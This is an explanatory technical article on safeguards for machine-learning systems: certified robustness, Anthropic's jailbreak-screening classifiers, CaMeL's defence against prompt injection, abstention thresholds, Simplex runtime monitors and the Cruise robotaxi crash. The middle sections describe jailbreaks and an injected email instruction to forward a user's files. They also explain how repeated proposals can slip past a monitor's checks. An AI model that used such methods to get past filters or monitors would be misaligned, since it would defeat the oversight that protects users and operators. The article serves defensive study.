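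Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, this only establishes that a noisy copy gets that label with a probability of at least about 0.9993, which limits the certified distance to 1.6 when the noise level σ is 0.5. Stronger noise can certify larger distances but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 raised certified accuracy from zero to 24.0% at a distance of 2, but lowered it from 52.4% to 37.4% at a distance of 1.

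The 10,000 runs took 14 seconds per image on one GPU, even for small photographs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times as fast.

Lipschitz networks need only one run because their designers restrict every layer so that a change in the input can't produce a larger change in the scores. The certified distance is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. If "stop" scores 2.0 and "yield" scores 1.3, the distance is 0.7 / 1.41, or about 0.5. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion weights in *LipNeXt*.

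A verification program instead takes an ordinary network and tries to prove that its answer is stable. The computation required can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports average times of about two and five minutes per image for two verifiers on small CIFAR-10 networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes such checking as a major bottleneck for further progress.

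| Method and images | Changes covered | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, CIFAR-10 | Each value by up to 2/255 | 54.0% | 39.5% | About two minutes |
| Smoothing with σ = 0.5, ImageNet | Euclidean distance up to 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 10,000 runs |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Euclidean distance up to 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | One run |
| LipNeXt trained for smaller changes, ImageNet | Euclidean distance up to 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | One run |

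Smoothing certifies more than twice as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt at a distance of 1, though part of the gap may come from the different networks the two methods used. LipNeXt's certificates don't depend on chance, and a camera's computer could compute them for every frame if it could run the network fast enough.

A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues describe such errors in the code of an earlier Lipschitz method. The program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, but researchers found successful attacks within that distance more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct. Brau and colleagues also know of no transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with certificates for distances comparable to those of image networks.

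### Certificates against stickers

Stickers need a different defence because they can change a small area completely. PatchCleanser masks one part of the image at a time, with masks large and close enough together that at least one hides the sticker, wherever it is. It then adds a second mask in every possible position. If the first mask hides the sticker, a network that classifies masked images well gives the right label wherever the second mask goes. A wrong label caused by the sticker changes to the right one when a second mask hides the sticker.

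According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. It did far worse on traffic signs, certifying only 1.7% of images for one network and 4.8% for another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% by training the networks on masked images. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

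The two retrained networks labelled 80.9% and 85.7% of signs correctly when researchers added real adversarial patches. But those patches targeted the undefended networks, so only the certified figures hold against an adaptive attack. The method ran the network 666 times per image, which matches applying 36 masks one at a time and in every possible pair. At 20 milliseconds per run, each image would take about 13 seconds, far too long for a moving car.

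Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use one round of masks, arranged so that any possible sticker is hidden by a chosen number of them, k. The computation then grows with the number of masks instead of its square, and they report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's. When the predictions disagree, their rule chooses a label that appears exactly k times. This seems to assume that the sticker changes the label in every image where it remains visible. If it changed only most of them, the rule could fall back on a majority label that is wrong.

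### Screening text with classifiers

Text has no direct equivalent of the distance between pixel values, and someone can ask the same harmful question in many ways. Developers of language models therefore often use classifiers, which are models trained to screen inputs and outputs. They do this partly to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide information its safeguards should block.

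*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system with two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer after each token (a word or word fragment) and can stop it partway through. The developers wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, and a language model used them to generate training examples for both classifiers.

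Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a classifier-guarded prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Detection didn't prevent the harm because the system kept running, as the graphics card did after it detected a memory error.

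The prototype also refused many harmless requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate on users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points over the model without classifiers, and added 23.7% to the computation. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the prototype, so they don't show how well the improved version would resist human attackers.

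Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation the system needs by running a small check on every exchange and a larger one only on suspicious exchanges. They also had the classifier read each answer together with its question, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

| System | Compute, relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Share of users' requests refused |
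|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The system in the third row runs a small classifier, about a third the size of the large one, on every exchange and passes about 10% of exchanges to the large one. This takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much computation as running the large classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of the total.

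The system in the last row replaces the small classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights. The probe passes 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, so the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which explains the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

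Using two stages also makes false alarms less of a problem, because an alarm from the probe leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe can therefore be oversensitive without blocking many users. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges it sends to the second check end in a refusal. That decision depends about equally on the probe's score and the larger classifier's, which works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

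The evidence that the system that uses the least compute is also the most secure is weak. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The test questions and rewards also changed between systems. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, though only with substantial effort.

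### Keeping untrusted text from steering actions

A classifier judges what a text contains. A language model that acts for a user, for example by reading email and sending messages, faces a different threat called prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions in an email or on a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what malicious text can do even if no filter recognises it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes its two parts as a planner that never receives the outputs of tools or other agents, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but makes no decisions.

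Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. The planner writes a short program that opens the email, has the quarantined model extract the date, and creates the calendar entry. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the system doesn't forward them, because the program has no step for that.

Separating the two models protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use, so the email can still supply a false date. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every action. For example, the policy can block the program from sending a private document to an address that came from an email. Permissions for whole tools are less precise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system simply allows email, an injected instruction can send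 out private data in a plausible message.

The protection depends on the policies and on the program that enforces them. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. The planner can't read emails, so it can't easily plan for a request such as "do whatever this email asks". The separation also doesn't stop jailbreaks, because the planner trusts the user.

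### What an imperfect filter is worth

Filters that attackers can defeat may still slow them down. Testers needed 30 hours to find the one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's cheapest system. Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less useful. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues studied lowered a model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%.

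Xu and colleagues add that the operator of an online service can learn from failed attempts. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and the operator closes an account after the first caught attempt, an attacker needs 20 accounts on average to succeed once, instead of being able to keep trying from the same one.

The main objection is that a high detection rate can create false confidence, especially if it was measured on fixed attacks. An operator who believes a filter catches 98% of attacks may drop other safeguards or give the model riskier tasks. Filters also block legitimate requests. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, and 0.38% means 3,800. This may affect researchers more than others, because Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately to shut a service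 down.

An input filter helps most when attackers have to test their attacks on a system that its operator is monitoring. It helps less against someone designing a sticker to fool a car's camera, because they can buy the same car and test stickers in a garage, where the manufacturer never sees the failed attempts.

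## Abstaining and switching to a fallback

When a check flags an input or an answer as suspect, the system must either abstain or switch to a fallback. A program that reads medical scans can abstain, meaning it gives no answer and passes the scan to a doctor. A moving car still has to be steered, so it needs a fallback, a simpler and better understood component that takes over the controls.

### Chow's rule

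Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 and passing a case to a person costs 5. If the system's answer is right with probability p, answering costs 100(1 − p) on average. This is less than the cost of a handover when

100(1 − p) < 5, which means p > 0.95.

The system should therefore abstain whenever its probability of being right is below 95%. In general, if an error costs E and a handover costs H, the threshold is 1 − H/E. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces this rule to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. *Odds Law* (2026) also expresses the rule as odds. The system should answer only if the odds of being right are better than (E − H) to H, which here is 95 to 5, or 19 to 1.

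For example, an error might cost 100 and handing over a case might cost 5. A system is 99% likely to be right on each of 900 cases and 80% likely on each of another 100. If it answers everything, it makes 29 errors on average, which cost 2,900. If it hands over the 100 harder cases, it makes nine errors on average, and the total cost is 900 + 500 = 1,400. Handing over everything would cost 5,000.

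The handover cost should include mistakes by the person who takes over. If the doctor misreads 2% of the scans, a handover costs 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7, and the threshold falls to 93%.

### Error rate against share answered

Often nobody knows the costs in advance, so researchers report how the error rate changes as a system answers more or fewer cases. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To draw the curve, they sort the answers by confidence and lower the threshold step by step. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its sixth, ninth and tenth most confident answers are wrong:

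| Answers given, most confident first | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The area under this curve is the average of the error rates at all ten steps, here 9.6%. If the three wrong answers had been the three least confident, the area would be 6.5%, the lowest possible with three errors.

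A single accuracy figure can't replace the curve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%.

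Which model is better depends on the penalties for errors and handovers. With a penalty of 100 per error and 5 per handover, the cautious model's total is 480 per hundred questions and the second model's is 900. If the penalty per error is only 20, the totals are 476 and 260. The second model might match the first if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

### When confidence is wrong

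Chow's rule depends on calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. Suppose a model assigns 97% confidence to a group of answers, but only 85% of them are right. The rule accepts them all, and the average loss per answer is 15, three times the loss from a handover.

A model that is calibrated on average can still be overconfident on the cases the system accepts. Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on half its cases and is right on 90% of them, and reports 63% on the rest and is right on 70%. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, but if the system accepts only the high-confidence half, the model is overconfident on the accepted cases. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Fisch and colleagues that standard classifiers with an option to abstain can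 be poorly calibrated on the cases they accept.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is also different from ranking right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Another model might assign 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Chow's threshold of 95% would accept all of its answers, but a threshold of 98.5% would reject only the wrong ones.

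A designer can find a better confidence threshold for abstaining by testing the model on cases with known answers. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a stricter threshold can't raise the expected error rate as long as less confident answers are at least as likely to be wrong as more confident ones. This condition can fail when the inputs change. If a model is very confident about unfamiliar images and usually wrong about them, a stricter threshold discards correct answers and keeps those errors.

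### Abstention in language models

Some developers train a language model to say so when it doesn't know the answer. Others let the model answer, then withhold the answer if a separate confidence score is too low. TruthRL, a training method of the first kind, gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the expected reward for answering is p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 50%. The method therefore encourages guesses that would break a rule of answering only when p is above 95%. A penalty of 19 for wrong answers would match that rule in theory, but Zhang and colleagues found that changing the reward for abstaining hardly changed how often the trained model answered.

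They also worked out where the benefit of such training comes from. If a model is wrong on a share r₀ of questions before any abstention, and it then answers a share c, its error rate is

r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

Here D is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, and A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and withholds 20 answers, 16 of them wrong. It answers the other 80 and gets 14 wrong, an error rate of 17.5%. If training also corrects a net four answers, the rate falls to 12.5%.

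Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on were ones the original model had got wrong. Abstaining based on a separate score, which checks whether several sampled answers agree in meaning, did as well at 84.6%, while using a simple probability score reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers rather than from better choices about when to abstain.

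Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used a probe of the model's internal activity to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, the error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other training methods. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and the new method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its main benefit is that an operator can change the threshold for withholding answers without retraining the model. Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence less informative, so developers need to refit the probe afterwards.

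The choice of confidence score can greatly affect how many questions a model can answer within an error limit. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model with about seven billion weights answered science questions and then checked its own answers. With an error limit of 10%, it could answer 46.3% of the questions when it used this check as its confidence score, compared with 0.9% when it used the average likelihood of the words in its answer. Self-checking was less useful on questions designed around common misconceptions. It lowered the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5% when the model answered 80% of the questions, but using the total likelihood of the words lowered it to 37.5% without a second check.

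### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, originally so that engineers could safely try out new controllers on running systems. In a moving machine, the main controller normally drives, and it may be an unverified neural network. A fallback controller, simple enough for engineers to prove how it will behave, can take over. A monitor lets the main controller drive only while the fallback could still bring the machine to safety.

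The monitor only has to check whether the machine is still in the recoverable region, the set of conditions from which the fallback can succeed. It doesn't have to assess whether the network's decisions are good. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large language models. A monitor can also use other triggers, such as a score for unfamiliar inputs.

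Suppose a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at speed v. The fallback brakes with deceleration a after a delay t, so the car needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 15 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car covers 3 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore switch at least 25.5 metres before the obstacle. Small changes in the assumptions move this point considerably:

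| Conditions | Latest switching distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 25.5 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds | 27.0 m |
| Checks every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes act | 29.9 m |
| As in the first row, but on a wet road with 3 m/s² of braking | 40.5 m |
| As in the first row, but at 30 m/s | 96.0 m |

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), a small neural network balances a pole on a motor-driven arm. An instability index is 0 when the pole is upright and at rest, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can certainly recover. The monitor switches to the fallback at 1 and returns control only when the index falls below 0.1, because with a single threshold the controllers could alternate rapidly. When the researchers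 pushed the pole hard, the fallback took over and steadied it, and the monitor then returned control to the network.

The argument that a system with a fallback is safe has four premises: the monitor measures the true state, the fallback works, the switch happens early enough, and the main controller can't undermine any of these.

### Does the monitor measure the true state?

The 25.5-metre rule assumes that the monitor has located the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Perception Simplex, a design whose monitor looks for obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The monitor uses a geometric method rather than a neural network. This method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method.

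This guarantee limits the car's speed. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, for example, the monitor is sure to detect a half-metre-high obstacle only within 30 metres. With the braking figures above, the car can stop in that distance only at speeds up to about 16 m/s, and it must drive more slowly to be sure of stopping for a lower obstacle.

The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator by replaying commands the network had given on an empty road when there was an obstacle in the lane. The unprotected car hit the obstacle in all ten runs, while cars with either Perception Simplex or the new design stopped in time in every run. However, the guarantee assumes that the sensors work, and the tests included no sensor failures.

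Sometimes a working sensor can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every possible monitor. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let β be the chance that the monitor blocks the action when it is safe, and α the chance that it makes an error in the dangerous situation by permitting something unsafe. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. Then

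α + β + δ ≥ 1.

A dark patch on the road may be a shadow or a deep hole. If shadows and holes produce identical readings, a monitor that lets the car cross 99% of shadows must also let it drive into at least 99% of holes. If δ is 0.3 and the monitor stops the car at 10% of shadows, it must still let the car drive into at least 60% of holes.

A better sensor can increase δ. Otherwise, the designer can keep the car off roads that might have such holes, or have it slow to a speed that is safe in either case. If no such speed exists, the fallback has to take over.

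### Does the fallback work?

A fallback can work as designed and still fail because conditions differ from those its designers assumed. If the monitor switches at 25.5 metres but a wet road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s.

Perception Simplex also assumes that obstacles stand still. An obstacle moving away gives the car more room, so the guarantee still holds. But if another car approaches at 15 m/s, it covers 48 metres in the 3.2 seconds that the first car needs to stop. The monitor would have to switch to the fallback while the other car is still 73.5 metres away for the first car to stop before they meet, and even then the other car could still hit it.

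In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied route failures by corrupting the planner's commands in a simulator, so that the car might skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or exceed its fuel budget. A conventional Simplex monitor detected none of these faults because it checked only for dangers such as collisions. With this monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without it.

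A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised this to 73%. In all 30 remaining failures, the fallback had taken over but couldn't finish the mission. It could slow down and follow the lane, but it couldn't plan a new route. Most of these failures also involved a breach of the driving-safety limits, and 21 happened in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness was recovery rather than detection. They are probably right, but late or missing detection also contributed to nine of the failures, and a fallback that takes over late has less time to recover.

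### Does the switch come early enough?

If the monitor checks only the current state, the main controller's next command may push the system out of the recoverable region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires predicting the next state. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was smaller than the real one. Leaving it out caused no failures in their tests.

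Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested how far ahead a monitor needs to predict. Their wheeled robot, designed for deliveries on pavements, had to stay within one metre of its path. They reversed the main controller's steering, and the monitor had to switch to a verified fallback in time. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the robot would be one or more steps later.

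In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same simple equations as the proof, looking one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. The result changed when a more realistic simulator added wheel slip and sensor noise, and changed again on the physical robot:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation in the realistic simulator, circular path | Largest deviation of the physical robot |
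|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 seconds) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 seconds) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 seconds) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 seconds) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the equations, but they didn't describe the robot well enough. The realistic simulator gave a much better estimate of the margin. Ten steps seemed to be enough in the simulator, but the physical robot still broke the one-metre limit three times with that setting.

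All three violations happened when the monitor could choose between two fallbacks, one slower and one faster. Having both was meant to let the main controller drive for longer, and in the simple simulation it did. The robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path when the monitor switched, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone. Using more of the recoverable region leaves less margin for errors in the equations.

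### Can the main controller undermine the monitor?

Simplex is attractive for machine learning because developers retrain their models often. If safety depends only on the monitor and the fallback, they can replace the main controller without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues show that a common method of certification makes the safety argument depend on the main controller as well.

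The method tests each proposed action separately and allows a small chance, such as 5%, of accepting an unsafe one. This is fine if the controller makes only one proposal, but many planners try again after a rejection or generate a batch of proposals and use one that passes. Each extra proposal is another chance for an unsafe action to be accepted, just as repeated attempts help an attacker get past an input filter. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for 50. If the errors always occur together, the chance stays at 5%. In the worst case, where they never overlap, it reaches 50% for ten proposals and 100% for 20.

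The solution is to certify the whole set of permitted actions at once. Suppose the monitor estimates that an obstacle is between 30 and 34 metres away. Before checking any proposal, it computes which commands would still let the car stop within 30 metres, and it accepts only those. The planner can then make any number of proposals without raising the risk, because an unsafe command can pass only if the estimated range is wrong. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible controller, the risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the permitted set contains any unsafe action.

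Small risks also add up over time. If the range has a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each check, and the monitor checks ten times a second, the guaranteed upper limit on the total risk reaches 100% after 17 minutes. The actual risk may be much lower, but the proof no longer guarantees anything. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend ranges that hold for an entire trip with a stated probability. They also warn against combining separate ranges carelessly, because if 13 measurements each have an independent 95% chance of being within range, all 13 are within range only 51% of the time.

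The controller must also be unable to bypass the monitor. Skipping the check when the controller reports high confidence saves time, but an overconfident network could then take any action unchecked. The proof does not show how to compute which actions are safe, which may be the hardest part for a complicated machine.

Separating the software helps prevent a bypass. Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, to separate the neural network from the monitor, the fallback and the motors. The monitor for the pole also switches to the fallback if the network's output arrives late. The slowest output took 3.98 milliseconds, which left little margin in a control cycle that allowed only 4.

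A small rover used the same design to drive along a corridor. When the LiDAR detected something nearby, the fallback limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The fallback slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course.

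The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the rover's side zones small to avoid needless stops. They considered this safe because the network could never ask for more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. One successful run doesn't show that the side zones would be large enough at the higher speed.

### The cost of needless switching

Chow's rule applies to the monitor too. If a needless stop costs 5 and a collision costs 10,000, the monitor should switch when the chance of a collision exceeds about 0.05%. Of the stops made right at that threshold, 1,999 in every 2,000 are needless. Stopping that readily is sensible if the costs are right, but the costs depend on the traffic, and a sudden stop can itself cause a crash.

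In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, Perception Simplex braked for obstacles in the next lane because its monitor had no information about lanes. The car finished only one of ten runs past such an obstacle, although it was never on course to hit the obstacle. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the neural network's lane detection. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. It finished seven of ten runs, taking 15.1 seconds on average. The unprotected car finished all ten, taking 10.5 seconds on average.

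This improvement weakens the separation between the network and the monitor. Bansal and colleagues let the monitor use lane detection because it doesn't depend on obstacle detection or feed into it, but they forbid any result that the obstacle detector also relies on, since one error could then affect both. In their tests, however, they assumed the lanes were always correct. If the network misses an obstacle and places it in the wrong lane, the new monitor may only release the accelerator where the old one would have braked.

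Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 20% of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. By their formula, the crash risk when both errors occur is then 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no monitor. Bansal and colleagues treat double errors as outside the guarantee of either design. Such errors may not be rare, though, because one network produces both the lane and obstacle results from the same sensor data, and glare could spoil both.

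A monitor can also let the main controller correct its own error. In a second simulator, the monitor sent the location of the missed obstacle to the planner so that it could plan a new route, and braked only if that route was unsafe. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. This works only if the planner responds before the car must brake.

A monitor that looks further ahead can switch to the fallback less often. In Tsai and Hariri's tests with faulty commands, a monitor that looked one step ahead activated the fallback about 17 times per run, and the system completed 52% of missions. With four steps, the monitor activated it about five times and the system completed 72%, because the monitor could reject a bad plan while a short intervention was still enough. On runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, and this rate didn't rise or fall steadily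 as it looked further ahead.

On the delivery robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per check on average and 4.1 at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. In their last test, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network trained to imitate a human driver as the main controller. They set the monitor to look 12 steps ahead, although only a 15-step setting had kept the robot within its limit in every earlier test. Apart from switches at the start and end of the route, the fallback took over once per run on average, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Even a cautious monitor may seldom intervene when the main controller rarely fails, but three runs are too few to show how it would handle a rare failure.

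## When stopping is not safe

A monitor can switch in time and the fallback can work exactly as designed, and the system may still do harm if it ends up in a dangerous state. A car that brakes perfectly and then stands on a railway crossing is an example. Engineers distinguish four ways of responding to a fault:

| Response | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Goes to a state in which it should do no harm | Train brakes that air pressure holds off, so a burst pipe applies them |
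| Fail-silent | Stops producing output instead of producing wrong output | A flight computer with two processors that shuts down if their results differ |
| Fail-operational | Keeps doing its job | An automatic landing system that completes the landing after one of its channels fails |
| Gradual degradation | Keeps working with less speed, range or accuracy | A car engine that limits its power when a sensor fails, so the driver can reach a garage |

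A fail-silent part, which stops producing output when it fails, isn't necessarily safe. If a car's only steering computer goes silent, the car can't steer. Adding a second computer that can take over makes the pair fail-operational, meaning the steering still works after one computer fails. This takes two computers instead of the three needed for a majority vote, but each computer has to detect its own errors.

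A system can be fail-safe only if it can reach, in time and from every situation, a state in which it harms no one. A stopped train is usually in such a state, but not in a burning tunnel, so many trains let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake until the train is out of the tunnel.

### An aircraft over the ocean

An airliner is safe when parked, but over an ocean it may be three hours from the nearest runway. It can never be safely switched off in the air, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning able to keep working after a fault, for at least those three hours.

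Suppose each of two engines fails once in 100,000 hours on average. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that either fails is about 1 in 5,000. If one fails three hours from an airport, the chance that the other fails before landing is 3 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both engines would fail on about six flights in a billion. They were not independent in January 2008, when ice in the fuel system cut the thrust of both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 within seconds of each other, shortly before it reached Heathrow. The aircraft came down short of the runway, and everyone survived.

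The time a system needs to reach a safe state also determines how capable its fallback must be. A controller that brakes a car has to work for a few seconds, while one that replaces a neural network in an aircraft may have to fly the plane for hours and then land it.

### A car that should have stayed still

The driverless-car industry calls the state a car should reach after a problem a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is too strong. The standard defines the term only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk need not be minimal.

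On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. She entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, when it was travelling at 8.2 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needed 4.2 metres to stop, which left 0.28 seconds to react. It took about half a second to command the brakes. The car hit her at 30 km/h and ran over her with a front wheel before it stopped.

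A twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software responded to a collision by either pulling the car over out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending partly on where the impact was. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. The car dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, for six metres at up to 12 km/h.

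Pulling over was based on the assumptions that the software had correctly identified what the car had hit and that the space beneath the car was clear. But the software had lost track of the pedestrian during the first collision, and it didn't recognise her legs, which were visible in a side camera throughout. So the choice between two safe states depended on the perception that had just failed. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a degraded mode. Without that, it might have dragged her for 30 metres. Gradual degradation limited the harm even though the software never identified why the wheel was slipping.

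Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes how the car asked for remote help but didn't wait for it. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over quickly because the city had criticised them for blocking traffic, though the investigation Cruise commissioned gives no reason.

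California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that would have kept the car still. It estimated that the flaw could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet driving 100,000 miles a day, that means once every 100 to 1,000 days, so even long road tests could easily miss it. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024.

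Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote help, and that it not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. This is a sensible default because an unnecessary wait blocks a lane for a few minutes, while moving at the wrong time can maim someone.

### Cars that waited for help

Waiting for a person works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in nearly a third of San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

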